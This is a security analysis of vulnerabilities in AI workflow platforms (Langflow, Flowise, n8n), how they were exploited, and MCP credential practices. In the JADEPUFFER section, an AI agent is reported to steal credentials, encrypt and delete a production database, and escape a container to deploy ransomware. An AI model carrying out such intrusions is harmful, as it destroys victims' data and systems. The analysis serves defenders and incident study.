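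Automatic login also made other flaws worse. An attacker who lacked the identifier of a public workflow could log in and create a public workflow. *CVE-2026-9103* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, adds that the superuser tokens were long-lived and that loose rules about requests from other websites could expose them. Obsidian had reported the same kind of rule a year earlier.

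It is less clear how many exposed servers had the setting on. In April 2025 Sunkavally wrote that most Langflow servers on the internet required a login. Condon, writing about the file-upload flaw in 2026, stressed that Langflow did not require one by default. Neither gave a count. Both could be right, since the number of exposed servers rose steeply over that period and the newer operators may have been less careful.

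### The October 2026 advisories

On 28 October 2026, IBM published four more flaws that affect every version of Langflow from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) lists two that score 9.8 and that attackers can exploit without an account. CVE-2026-93680 lets attackers bypass authentication, and CVE-2026-110186 lets them execute code.

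IBM says one of the four flaws lets an attacker run code without logging in, through "model context protocol tool enumeration". This is a request for a server's list of tools, which Langflow answers because it can offer its workflows as tools. IBM does not explain how the request leads to code execution.

In August, IBM's *Security Bulletin* on authentication flaws reported that the function guarding Langflow's MCP projects required a key only for certain listed login modes, and that the list left out the default mode, "none". When a component called MCP Composer was on, Langflow treated callers without a key as the superuser. IBM described this as an incomplete fix of an earlier problem.

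It used nearly the same words in October for another of the four flaws, "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, takes this to be one of the two critical flaws. That fits the description of CVE-2026-93680, although The Hacker News does not match the flaw to a number. IBM also doesn't say whether turning off automatic login protects a server. The public Metasploit Framework, a collection of attack tools for security testers, has a module for CVE-2026-93680 that lists a server's tools without logging in. The module runs no code on the server, and its author tested it with automatic login on. As of 3 November, Cornelißen knew of no attacks using the October flaws.

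Attackers need an account to exploit the remaining two flaws. One involves Langflow's Agentic Assistant, a built-in AI helper that writes components. A user with few privileges could make it produce code that runs operating-system commands. The other flaw could leak stored credentials.

Only version 1.13.0 fixes all four flaws, and IBM offers no workaround. Version 1.12.8 came out the same day but still has the flaws, so an operator who updated to the newest 1.12 release would have remained exposed.

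| Langflow flaw | Way in | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Code checker, no login | Before 1.3.0 | 1.3.0 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Code checker, through a victim's browser | Up to at least 1.6.9 | Safer defaults planned for 1.7 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Public workflows | Up to 1.8.2 | 1.9.0 |
| CVE-2026-48519 | Public workflows | Before 1.9.2 | 1.9.2 |
| CVE-2026-5027 | File uploads | Before 1.9.0 | 1.9.0 |
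| CVE-2026-9198 | Code checker, through automatic login | 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 | 1.10.1 |
| CVE-2026-93680 and CVE-2026-110186 | Authentication bypass; code execution without a login | 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 | 1.13.0 |

By 30 October 2026, the KEV catalog listed six Langflow flaws, none of them from the October bulletin. They include CVE-2025-3248, CVE-2026-33017 and CVE-2026-9198, which CISA added in August. A fourth is CVE-2026-0770, another flaw in the code checker. Vaghela reports in *Langflow AI Untrusted Control Sphere Remote Code Execution* that it affects versions up to 1.7.3.

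CISA's catalog lags behind the attacks. A week after VulnCheck reported that attackers were using the file-upload flaw, CISA had still not listed it, according to The Stack. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* reported attacks on CVE-2026-0768, another code checker flaw, but it was not in the catalog on 1 September, according to Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* (2026). A company that patches only what CISA lists would have left both flaws open while attackers were using them.

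### Flowise's form for adding MCP servers

Flowise is a low-code platform written in JavaScript and is much like Langflow. One of its components connects a workflow to an outside MCP server using settings that the user pastes into a form. These settings are plain data, a few names and values in a standard format, so a program can read them without running any code.

Flowise instead read the settings by passing the text to a JavaScript feature that runs text as a program. This method tolerates small formatting mistakes that a strict parser would reject, but it also executes any code in the text, with full access to the server's files and commands. The flaw, CVE-2025-59528, has a severity score of 10. It affects versions 2.2.7-patch.1 to 3.0.5, and version 3.0.6 fixes it.

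An attacker needed only an API token for the Flowise server. The flaw is separate from OX Security's bypass of Flowise's list of permitted commands. OX's attack abused a command that Flowise meant to run, but this one took effect while Flowise was reading the settings, before it started any MCP server, so stricter checks on the command would not have stopped it.

### The January 2026 flaw in n8n

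n8n is an older and broader automation tool that later added AI agents. Its flaw rated 10, CVE-2026-21858, began as a way to read files.

Some n8n workflows start with a web form where visitors can upload a document. n8n normally saves the upload in a temporary place and records its location. The vulnerable code used that record without checking that the request was a file upload. A visitor could send a different kind of request with a made-up record that gave the location of a file already on the server. n8n would then pass that file into the workflow as if the visitor had uploaded it, and the workflow might show the visitor its contents.

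The security company Cyera, which found the flaw, showed how it could lead to control of the server. An n8n machine stores its user database and the secret it uses to sign logins as files. With both, an attacker could forge an administrator's login and then build a workflow that runs commands, which n8n allowed administrators to do. A file-reading flaw would rarely get the highest possible severity score in ordinary software, but n8n's stored secrets could give an attacker access to an account that could run code.

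The flaw affects n8n versions from 1.65.0 up to, but not including, 1.121.0, and only servers with a suitable form workflow were open to the attack. n8n released the fixed version on 18 November 2025, about seven weeks before Cyera published its findings on 7 January 2026, so operators who updated promptly were protected before the details came out.

*n8n < 1.123.22*, a scanner entry from Pentest-Tools.com, covers another n8n flaw, CVE-2026-27493, published on 25 February 2026. It again involves forms and needs no login, but this time the problem is in expressions, the small formulas that n8n evaluates inside a workflow's fields. According to the entry, the flaw was not in the KEV catalog, though CISA listed a different n8n expression flaw, CVE-2025-68613, in March 2026. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued another n8n notice, AV26-1160, on 14 November 2026, according to *Bulletin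 de sécurité n8n AV26-1160 alerte* (2026) from the French-language news site K-Pulse 360.

### How many servers strangers can reach

Companies that scan the internet publish counts of these platforms, usually when a flaw is in the news. The Langflow counts below come from Censys, which catalogues internet-connected machines, and from OX Security. The n8n count comes from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that warns network owners about vulnerable systems.

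| Platform | Date | Servers reachable from the internet | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | April 2025 | More than 500 | Censys |
| Langflow | Published April 2026 | More than 915 | OX Security |
| Langflow | June 2026 | About 7,000 | Censys |
| Flowise | April 2026 | More than 12,000 | VulnCheck |
| n8n, unpatched only | 11 January 2026 | About 60,000 | Shadowserver |

Censys's two Langflow figures suggest a fourteenfold rise in 14 months. Some of that rise must be real, because Langflow became much more popular. It had more than 50,000 GitHub stars in April 2025 and 145,000 by the following February. But a count also depends on how the scanner recognises the software, and growth alone does not easily explain the gap between OX's 915 and Censys's 7,000 a few months later. Shadowserver's n8n count also fell from about 105,000 within days. Operators may have patched tens of thousands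 of servers in a weekend, but a change in the counting is at least as likely.

None of the Langflow or Flowise counts shows how many servers an attacker could break into. They include servers with the latest version and a strong password, and probably some decoys, since VulnCheck and others deliberately run vulnerable Langflow servers to watch attackers. Shadowserver's count leaves out patched servers but doesn't show which of the rest have a suitable form. The counts also miss servers inside company networks that CVE-2025-34291 could reach through an employee's browser, because scans can't find them.

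### A design problem or closer scrutiny?

Langflow's list of flaws grew very quickly in 2026. On 29 October, the day after its bulletin on the four flaws, IBM published CVE records for 29 others. The list alone doesn't show whether the software is badly designed or many more people have started looking at it.

There is good evidence that scrutiny has increased. Many of the 2026 flaws affect every version since 1.0.0, so they existed long before anyone reported them. Better tools are also finding them. Levin (2026), in *depthfirst Finds Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow*, describes how his company's automated system found a critical flaw in public workflows. He calls Langflow "a nightmare of false positives" for a standard scanner, presumably because it intentionally runs user code in so many places.

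The standard for what counts as a vulnerability has also become stricter. In 2025, running commands on the server as a logged-in user was considered a feature. By August 2026 Langflow had a setting that forbids custom components, and IBM's *Security Bulletin* of 24 August treats ways around it as vulnerabilities. Two of the three flaws in that bulletin are bypasses of this setting, and one scores 9.9. Sunkavally would probably have found them unremarkable a year earlier. Part of the increase in CVE numbers therefore comes from Langflow promising its operators more protection than it used to.

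Scrutiny is a weaker explanation for why the flaws recur in the same places. Five of the flaws described above end in the code checker (CVE-2025-3248, CVE-2025-34291, CVE-2026-0768, CVE-2026-0770 and CVE-2026-9198). Researchers tend to search near known flaws, which explains some of the clustering, but each time they found working attacks in code the maintainers had already gone over.

Public workflows show the same pattern. The third flaw in the August bulletin, CVE-2026-19286, was in a newer public route that let other AI agents call a Langflow agent. Langflow's other public routes had a guard that stopped strangers from running code, but the new route did not use it. As long as the server can run any code that reaches it, each new feature needs its own guard, and one missing guard is enough for an attacker to take over the machine.

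This problem predates AI and also affects other low-code tools, such as Node-RED, which is common in factories and home automation. Help Net Security's *Attackers exploit critical Node-RED flaw to deploy Linux bot and backdoors (CVE-2026-58115)* (2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 an attacker sent one of VulnCheck's decoys an ordinary workflow, made of standard components, that ran a command as soon as it was installed. The targets were servers whose operators had not set up an administrator login. Siemens, which builds Node-RED into some industrial products, had given the flaw a severity score of 10. The attack involved no language model, but Node-RED has the same weakness as Langflow, because both run commands by design and are protected only by an optional login.

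For these reasons, I attribute the flaws mostly to design, and I think scrutiny explains why so many came to light in 2026.

Langflow's maintainers have explained little of their thinking in the coverage of these flaws. SecurityWeek asked for a statement about the file-upload flaw but had none by publication. In 2024 the maintainers let a fix lapse to keep existing features working, and in 2025 they left a dangerous default in place for at least four months after Obsidian's report. By December 2025 they were building a sandbox for the code checker. Version 1.12.0, released on 1 September 2026, added an optional sandbox for components that run code, and version 1.13.0 turned automatic login off.

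The last two changes address the design, so they should help more than adding a login check to another route. However, the sandbox is optional and protects only operators who turn it on, and the maintainers took more than three years after the first public report of the code checker flaw to offer it. The same concern applies to Flowise and n8n, where patching one form or settings field leaves the rest of the server just as able to run code.

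## What intruders did with compromised platforms, including ransomware

Since 2025, attackers able to run code on Langflow servers have copied the keys stored there, used the servers' computing power and network connections, and attacked other machines from them. Two public cases involve ransomware, which encrypts a victim's data so that attackers can demand payment for the decryption key. CrowdStrike describes one in a single caption, while the cloud security company Sysdig describes the other almost command by command.

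### Exploited flaws and attacks on decoys

VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws includes more Langflow flaws than CISA's. Before 2026, VulnCheck had evidence of attacks on only one Langflow flaw. By late August 2026 it had seen reports of attacks on 11 more, according to SecurityWeek, whereas CISA's catalog held six Langflow flaws two months later. VulnCheck added one of the flaws that CISA had not listed, CVE-2024-37014, only on 1 August 2026, although its identifier dates from 2024. Attackers were evidently exploiting old Langflow flaws as well as new ones.

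VulnCheck also counted more than 15,000 successful attacks on its own decoy servers through three of the flaws. The count includes no real victims, though SecurityWeek's wording could suggest 15,000 compromised companies. One automated scanner that returns to every decoy each day could account for thousands of the attacks. The figure does show that attackers are persistent and that their methods work on a vulnerable server.

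When intruders attacked decoy systems through CVE-2026-0768, VulnCheck saw them look for secret keys, SSH access and environment variables, which often include passwords. Most of the requests came from internet addresses in Russia, which show where the machines are but not who controls them.

### Stolen keys and free AI models

In March 2026 attackers began exploiting CVE-2026-33017, the flaw in Langflow's public workflows. Sysdig reports that they took keys and credentials that could give access to connected databases. Sysdig set up vulnerable decoys within hours of the advisory, so at least some of that evidence probably comes from machines with nothing valuable on them.

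In a later case, an attacker used the same flaw to steal Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys from a Langflow process. VPNCentral's *Hackers Exploit Langflow Flaw to Steal AWS Keys and Build NATS-Based Botnet* summarises Sysdig's findings. The attacker first checked that the keys worked, then used them to query the account's file storage, virtual machines, logs, user permissions and Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to AI models.

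The interest in Bedrock suggests a plan to run AI models at the victim's expense, which Sysdig calls LLMjacking. CrowdStrike saw something similar when it deliberately left cloud credentials in a public GitHub repository. Someone used them to look around the account, then tried to call one of Anthropic's Claude models in seven cloud regions. A victim might first notice the misuse on its cloud bill. Updating Langflow would not stop it, because the stolen keys keep working until someone replaces them.

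### Two botnets

Other attackers wanted only to add the machine to a botnet, a group of hijacked computers that one operator controls remotely, often to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. In 2025 the security company Trend Micro found attackers using CVE-2025-3248 to install a botnet program called Flodrix on unpatched Langflow servers. According to CyberMaterial's *Langflow Flaw Delivers Flodrix DDoS Botnet*, a small script ran on the server first, then fetched and installed the main program.

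*Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets* (Cashdollar, 2026) describes a second botnet that used the same flaw more than a year after it was fixed. Cashdollar, a researcher at Akamai, took the program apart and found that it was a variant of Gafgyt, a long-established family of botnet software. It could launch four kinds of flood attack, and its operator had written custom encryption to hide the commands it received. When it started, it printed a taunt aimed at the security journalist Brian Krebs.

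The program did not mine cryptocurrency, look for other machines to infect or set itself to start again after a reboot. Restarting the server would remove it, though the attacker could return through the same flaw. Cashdollar argues that AI servers attract botnet operators because they have fast connections and weak network controls. That is plausible, but nothing in the program is specific to AI, and it would run on any Linux server with the same type of processor. The operator may simply have added Langflow to a list of software that is easy to break into. Cashdollar does not estimate how many servers the botnet gained.

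These floods mostly harm third parties. The immediate effects on the company that owns the Langflow server are lost bandwidth and perhaps a complaint from its cloud provider. But an intruder who can install a flooding program could have read every stored key first, so finding a botnet program doesn't show that the keys are safe.

### Access for espionage

Researchers have also linked break-ins through Langflow to MuddyWater, an espionage group that US and British agencies describe as part of Iran's intelligence ministry. Such attributions usually depend on matching tools and servers, which other groups can copy or share. Espionage is also harder to confirm than ransomware because spies try to stay unnoticed and leave no ransom note.

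CVE-2025-34291, the Langflow flaw that works through an employee's browser, would suit a spy better than the other Langflow flaws because it reaches servers inside a company's network. CrowdSec's *CVE-2025-34291 Exploited in the Wild* dates the first attacks it observed to 23 January 2026, seven weeks after Obsidian Security published the flaw. Four months later, Singapore's cybersecurity agency (CSA) warned of active exploitation in *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026). It noted that Langflow had issued updates for the flaw in December 2025, so a fix was already available when the attacks CrowdSec observed began.

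### Cerber's ransom notes

The "hundreds of ransom notes" that CrowdStrike attributes to Cerber are the best public evidence that criminals used Langflow to deploy ransomware for money. CrowdStrike says the operators got in by exploiting CVE-2025-3248.

It names no victim and gives no date, ransom demand or payment for the Cerber attacks. It also leaves out the most useful fact for a defender, which is whether the ransomware encrypted only the Langflow servers or spread to the rest of a company's network. The phrase "hundreds of ransom notes" is consistent with either. An encrypted Langflow server is a nuisance if the company can rebuild it from a saved copy of its workflows, but encrypted file servers and databases could stop the company from working.

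CrowdStrike responds to break-ins for its customers, so it may well have seen the damage firsthand, and it has little reason to invent the detail. Its finding is credible evidence that ransomware operators entered through Langflow, but outsiders cannot check it or learn much from it.

### JADEPUFFER, from a Langflow server to a production database

Far more is publicly known about an attack in late June 2026. Clark (2026), Sysdig's director of threat research, describes it in *JADEPUFFER* as the first documented ransomware attack that an AI agent ran from start to finish. Sysdig named the operator JADEPUFFER.

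The attack began on an internet-facing Langflow server that was still vulnerable to CVE-2025-3248 about 15 months after Langflow released the fix. The agent identified the machine and then searched it for keys to AI services, cloud accounts, databases and cryptocurrency wallets. The search specifically included the Chinese cloud providers Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, as well as the big American ones. The agent also copied Langflow's own database, which held credentials and user records, then read the copies and deleted them.

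Next, the agent scanned for other services that the Langflow server could reach and tried their default passwords. The default password worked on MinIO, a program for storing large numbers of files. The agent listed MinIO's storage areas, which included backups, machine-learning files and records of how the cloud systems were set up. It then opened files whose names suggested they contained passwords and found a pair of access keys in one of them. Finally, it scheduled a task on the Langflow server that contacted the attacker every 30 minutes.

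The real target was another server, which Clark describes as a production machine exposed to the internet. It ran a MySQL database and Nacos, Alibaba software that stores the settings programs need to find and connect to each other. The agent logged in to the database as root, the account with full control.

It then tried several ways to take over Nacos, including a login bypass that researchers published in 2021. It also tried to forge a login token with Nacos's default signing key, which has been public since 2020, but this failed because the server's owner had replaced the key. However, the agent had full control of the database where Nacos keeps its user accounts, so it could still add its own administrator there.

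For about eight minutes the agent also tested whether it could get from the database to its host machine. It then made an encrypted copy of all 1,342 configuration items in Nacos, deleted the originals and their history, and created a new table containing a ransom note with a Bitcoin address and an email contact. Two minutes later it rewrote the note to include the exact number of items.

The agent then began deleting entire databases. According to a comment in its code, they were "high-ROI" (high return on investment) and the attacker had already backed up the data. Clark found no evidence of a backup. When one deletion failed because records in another database depended on the data, the agent turned off the check that protects such links, deleted the database and turned the check back on.

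### Why paying would probably not have recovered the data

The agent generated a random encryption key and printed it once on the screen, but its code did not save the key or send it to the attacker. Clark therefore concludes that the victim could not have recovered the settings even by paying. Securonix's *JADEPUFFER Agentic Ransomware for Automated Database Extortion* reaches the same practical conclusion and recommends protected backups and tested restore procedures.

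Clark's conclusion may be slightly too strong. The agent read the output of its own scripts to correct its mistakes, so it could also have read the printed key, which would then have survived in its session log if the operator kept one. The script also included the key in the command it sent to the database, and a MySQL server that logs commands may have kept a copy. Even so, a victim would have had little reason to pay, because the operator seems to have made no plan to keep the key, and no key could have restored the databases the agent deleted outright.

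The note also overstated the strength of the encryption. It named AES-256, but the MySQL function the agent used defaults to AES-128, which has a shorter key. The victim still could not have broken it.

### The Langflow server was probably a decoy

Details in Clark's account suggest that at least part of the attack took place in a researchers' decoy, although the account reads like a single break-in from a company's Langflow server to its database. He writes that the agent responded to "planted" text on the target, and that one of the files it stole was saved "inside the jail", meaning a sealed-off environment, and logged as a captured item. Researchers who run decoys plant messages for intruders, which companies do not usually do on their own production servers, and Sysdig had been running vulnerable Langflow decoys since at least March.

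The second attack, in July, makes it even more likely that the server was a decoy. According to *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), the operator returned to the same Langflow server through the same flaw after Sysdig had published its first report. A real company would probably have updated or disconnected the machine by then, particularly if Sysdig was already watching it. Clark never calls the server a decoy, so this is an inference, though a strong one.

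If it was a decoy, the stored keys and the MinIO server with its default password were probably bait. The agent's behaviour is still evidence of what such an intruder does first, but not of how often real companies leave a file of keys behind a default password.

The evidence linking the two servers is also limited. Clark did not see the agent find the database's root password on the Langflow server, and he writes that its origin is unknown. His account does not show that both servers belonged to the same organisation. The database accepted connections from the internet, so anyone with the password could have attacked it from any computer. The intruder may have used the Langflow server only to hide where the attack came from.

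The public evidence on the ransomware attack shows an AI agent searching one machine for secrets and then attacking another with a password it apparently got elsewhere. It does not support the statement in HSToday's *The 'First' AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, an extract from a TechCrunch article, that the agent "moved through the target's network".

People who run decoys normally restrict outgoing traffic so that criminals cannot use the decoys to attack others. If Sysdig did so, it is unclear how the agent's commands reached a real production server. If it didn't, its decoy may have carried the attack. Clark calls the database's owner a victim and removes the names of its databases from the published code, which suggests a real organisation. But The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* notes that no victim, police force or other security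 company has confirmed the attack, and that Sysdig sells products meant to detect such attacks.

JADEPUFFER is therefore weak evidence that attackers can get from a company's Langflow server to its main database. This is technically possible wherever a platform stores a database password with broad rights, as it would for the accountant's invoice workflow, but neither of the two ransomware cases documents it.

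### ENCFORGE and the attack on AI model files

When the operator returned in July, the agent again searched for credentials and tried them on internal databases. It then found that the Langflow container could control Docker, the software that runs containers. Containers isolate programs from the rest of the machine, but a program that can control Docker can usually take over the whole machine. The agent tried to download ransomware, but the download failed. In under six minutes, it wrote and corrected a series of scripts to escape the container and run the ransomware on the host machine.

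Sysdig retrieved the program, called ENCFORGE, from the attacker's own server. It differs a good deal from the improvised scripts used in June.

| | June attack | July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption tool | The database's own encryption function | ENCFORGE, a purpose-built program |
| Target | Nacos settings in one database | About 180 types of file across a whole machine |
| Key | Printed once and not saved | Locked so that the attacker's private key can recover it |
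| Payment | Bitcoin address in the note | Instructions promised by email |
| Theft of data | Claimed in the code, with no evidence | No ability to send data out |

The 180 file types include formats for storing trained AI models, training data and search indexes for AI applications. The operator can name more types to encrypt, and the program's help text gives two AI model formats as examples. The Hacker News agrees with Clark that this shows deliberate targeting, because an ordinary ransomware author would have little reason to choose those examples.

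Clark's own findings suggest that ENCFORGE is a general file encryptor whose author made sure it covered AI files, although he writes that it is not a general encryptor adapted for AI systems. The 22 AI and data-science formats he names make up about an eighth of the list, which also covers Apple office documents and stored passwords. The program also contains code for shutting down Outlook and Word on Windows.

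Clark estimates that replacing a model that a company has trained further on its own data would cost between $75,000 and $500,000, mostly for computing and engineers' time. The cost would rise if the training data were on the same machine. A company with a backup could restore encrypted model files. Clark writes that nobody can restore them, even though he recommends keeping offline copies. A company that used an unmodified public model could download it again.

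It is unclear whether ENCFORGE encrypted anything. The final script launched it and counted the locked files, but Sysdig did not publish the count. The Hacker News concludes that the evidence shows an attempt but not its result. Clark's account also has a gap. He shows that the ransomware was missing from the container after the failed download, yet the later scripts tried to copy it from the same location. They had nothing to copy unless another download succeeded.

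The same operator was probably behind both attacks. The two ransom notes gave the same email address, and a copycat would gain nothing by sending victims to somebody else's mailbox. There is little evidence of a wider campaign. The agent labelled the July machine with a code that Clark thinks indicates many targets, but Sysdig has disclosed no other victims and did not answer The Hacker News's questions on the subject.

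### Evidence that an AI agent carried out the attack

Clark bases his claim mainly on how the attacker's code was written and how quickly it changed. The scripts were full of plain-language comments explaining why each step came next and which database was worth deleting first. People rarely annotate commands they will use only once, but language models routinely do. Sysdig captured more than 600 such scripts.

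The comments are good evidence that a language model wrote the code. They are weaker evidence that no person was involved between steps, because someone could have asked a chat assistant for each script and pasted it in. The timing of one repair, which happened while the agent was adding its own administrator account to Nacos, makes manual pasting much less likely.

| Time (UTC) | Step |
|---|---|
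| 19:34:24 | Created an administrator account |
| 19:34:36 | Tried to log in and failed |
| 19:34:48 | Tried the default login and prepared a simpler password |
| 19:35:07 | Deleted the account and rebuilt it with a different method |
| 19:35:18 | Logged in successfully |

The first script had probably stored a blank password because a helper program was missing. The corrected script was 15 lines long, avoided the helper program and arrived 31 seconds after the failed login. A person could hardly have read the error, found the cause and written the fix in that time, even with an assistant's help.

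Speed alone would not distinguish an agent from a prepared script. In one 2025 intrusion that CrowdStrike measured, the attacker moved from the first machine to the next in 27 seconds, and a script can be that fast. But a script can't easily find the cause of an error its author did not expect. The agent did this repeatedly, for instance when MinIO replied in a different format from the one requested and when the database refused a deletion.

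Clark's other evidence is the agent's response to the planted text. In sessions weeks apart, the agent took an action that made sense only if it had understood the text. This could be the strongest evidence, since ordinary attack software ignores such messages. But Sysdig has published neither the text nor the agent's response, so nobody outside the company can judge it.

Clark can't tell whether the Bitcoin address in the first ransom note came from the language model or the operator. It is an example address that appears throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation, so a model could have reproduced it from its training data. It is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, with every deposit moved out immediately. If the address came from the model, any ransom would have gone to a stranger.

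CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* adds that Sysdig found evidence of several AI models at work. The evidence it describes is the agent's search for keys to OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. That search shows what the agent was trying to steal but doesn't identify the model running it. Clark could not see the agent's settings or instructions.

### What the operator contributed

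Clark himself soon qualified the phrase "end to end". He told CyberScoop that a person had started the operation, provided the servers behind it and "chose a victim". The AI agent carried out the technical steps.

The press has been too certain about how the attacker got the database password. CyberScoop infers from its absence on the Langflow server that a person got it in an earlier break-in, and the TechCrunch extract in HSToday presents this as fact. ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* also reports that a person found the credentials. These reports may be right, since somebody or something had the password before the attack on the database began. But the operator could have bought it, guessed it or found it in an old leak. An earlier session of the same agent could have collected it, since Sysdig saw sessions over several weeks. If so, the agent did more of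 the work than these articles suggest.

In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, objects that many reports use the name JADEPUFFER for the AI agent, although Sysdig gave it to the operator. He argues that this hides the person responsible. He also thinks the operator was an amateur, because they let the agent encrypt data without keeping the key and did not supply a Bitcoin address. Walton is more certain about the address than Clark's evidence allows, but the lost key supports his view that the operator was an amateur.

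CrowdStrike had noticed the same pattern in 2025, when it found that less skilled attackers use AI to attempt things they could not otherwise do, then make mistakes because they can't recognise errors in the output. It also reported that some attackers had already used Claude Code and MCP tools to run operations with AI agents that needed little supervision. Sysdig's claim to a first therefore applies only to documented cases of ransomware.

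Clark concludes that running ransomware no longer requires skill, only the money to run an agent. The June attack supports this more strongly for destroying data than for extortion. An unskilled operator apparently wrecked a production database using old flaws and an exposed root account. But extortion depends on victims believing that paying will get their data back, and this operator seems to have had no dependable way to restore it and perhaps no way to collect the money.

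The agent spent about eight minutes testing ways out of the database before it encrypted anything, and defenders who noticed the root login could have used that time. Roey Eliyahu, the head of Salt Security, told ITPro that defenders now have seconds, not hours, between the first warning and serious damage, but the 31 seconds was the time for one repair, not the whole attack. Shane Barney of Keeper Security, quoted in The Decoder, makes the more modest assessment that an AI agent quickly exploited a failure to manage passwords. His company sells password management, but the details of the June attack support his view, since the agent would have had a much harder job without the root password.

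The July attack corrected the business mistakes of the June attack. ENCFORGE lets the holder of the private key decrypt the files, and in the ransom note the operator asks victims to write for payment instructions. Clark interprets this as the operator investing in better tools within days. The operator may instead have had ENCFORGE all along or got it from someone else, since the program already had a Windows version in progress and a companion tool for generating keys. Either way, the mistakes in the June attack are a poor guide to what the operator could do next.

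## Authentication and credentials in MCP connections

MCP connections use the same kinds of credentials that intruders copied from Langflow servers, and they often involve two logins. When the accountant's assistant emails an invoice through a remote MCP server, the host logs in to the server on the accountant's behalf, and the server logs in to the mail service on the firm's behalf.

A local server usually needs only the second login, because the host launches it on the accountant's machine. A remote server needs both, because anyone on the internet could send it a request. According to Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern*, developers decide most of what happens at the second login, including how the server stores its credentials.

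When an MCP server connects to a mail service, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server to pass on the host's token. The server must get a separate token for the mail service, so that a credential issued for one system does not work at another.

### Logging in with OAuth

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. The program receives an access token, a string that works like a key but can expire quickly and cover only certain actions. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a host gets an access token.

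The host first contacts the email server without a token. The server rejects the request and replies with the location of its authorisation server, which checks users' identities and issues tokens. The host then opens the authorisation server's login page in the accountant's browser. The accountant signs in and approves the permissions the host has requested, such as sending email.

The browser then brings a one-time code back to the host, which exchanges it for an access token. To make the exchange, the host must also supply a secret it created at the start, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it. From then on, the host attaches the token to every request.

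### What a thief gets from a key and from a token

Many local MCP servers use a long-lived API key. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reports that Claude Desktop on macOS kept these keys unencrypted in a settings file whose permissions let any user or program on the machine read it. Cursor and Windsurf saved conversations, including any keys users had typed into the chat, in similarly open files. Tighter permissions keep out other users, but not malware running under the user's own account.

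Suppose a thief copies the accountant's credentials and the firm doesn't notice for three weeks. The thief might find a Postmark key in the settings file, or a token that expires after an hour and can only be used to send email through the email MCP server.

| | Postmark key | One-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| Send email as the firm | Yes | Yes |
| Read email already sent | Yes | No |
| Where it works | At Postmark, from any computer | At one MCP server |
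| When it stops working | When someone replaces it | By 10 a.m. on Monday |

The thief could use the key to read 66 days of sent email, because Postmark keeps 45 days by default and nobody noticed the theft for three weeks. With the token, the thief could send fraudulent invoices for up to an hour but could not read any email.

Limiting what an access token can do makes it much safer. A one-hour token with full access to a mailbox would still give a program enough time to download a great deal of mail. Hosts also often hold a refresh token, which they use to get new access tokens without another login. A thief who steals the refresh token too can keep going after the access token expires. For hosts that can't keep a secret, such as desktop applications, the specification requires the authorisation server to replace the refresh token each time it is used. A stolen copy then stops working once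 the host has used that token, but malware that stays on the machine can copy the new one.

Some services don't support OAuth, so developers have to use a key instead. Trail of Bits recommends storing the key in the operating system's encrypted credential store.

### Astrix's survey of open-source servers

Astrix, which sells security for the credentials that programs use, surveyed open-source MCP servers on GitHub in 2025 (Skverer, 2025, *State of MCP Server Security 2025*).

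| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Servers that need credentials | 88% |
| Servers that rely on static API keys or personal access tokens | 53% |
| Servers that use OAuth | 8.5% |
| Servers that mention credentials of an unknown type | 26.4% |
| API keys passed through environment variables | 79% |

Astrix says it analyzed more than 5,200 servers, but its percentages are probably based on roughly 3,600. It downloaded README files from 5,205 repositories, and about 30% of those repositories turned out not to contain a real MCP server.

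A language model sorted the credentials into types using the README files, and no one examined the servers' code. Skverer admits that the model struggled with some questions, which partly explains the large "unknown" group. Even if every server in that group used OAuth, OAuth's share would be about 35%, well below the 53% for static keys. Classification is the survey's weakest step, but the main finding holds despite it, at least for the popular projects the survey favoured.

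The 79% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the specification prescribes environment variables for passing credentials to local servers. Astrix's own free tool also uses them, after fetching the key from an encrypted vault. The danger comes from the unprotected file that usually supplies the variable. Fetching keys from a vault removes that file, but, as Skverer acknowledges, it doesn't limit what a key can do or make it expire.

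### How the login rules changed

The first version of MCP, dated 5 November 2024, had no authorisation rules and left the matter to developers (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). The official changelogs record what each later version added.

| Version | Main changes to login rules |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | First authorisation framework, based on OAuth 2.1 |
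| 18 June 2025 | Hosts must name the server a token is for |
| 25 November 2025 | Hosts can request permissions step by step; a new way for hosts to identify themselves |
| 28 July 2026 | Hosts must check who issued a login response; credentials tied to their issuer; automatic registration deprecated |

The June 2025 change addressed malicious servers. Suppose the accountant adds a malicious calendar server that directs the host to the real email server's login page. The accountant signs in, the host passes the token to the calendar server, and that server's operator uses it to send email. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025), hosts must now state which server they want a token for. The email server must reject tokens issued for any other server. This protection works only if the authorisation server supports it, which MCP's rules cannot guarantee.

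The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol recommended a new way for a host program to identify itself to an authorisation server before a login. Many authorisation servers let any program register automatically, so an attacker can register one under a trusted name and have the login codes sent to his own address. A victim who approves the login request then gives the attacker access. Under the newer method, a program identifies itself by a web address where its developer publishes its details, and an outsider can't publish at that address. The method does not by itself stop a malicious program on the user's own machine from posing as a trusted desktop application.

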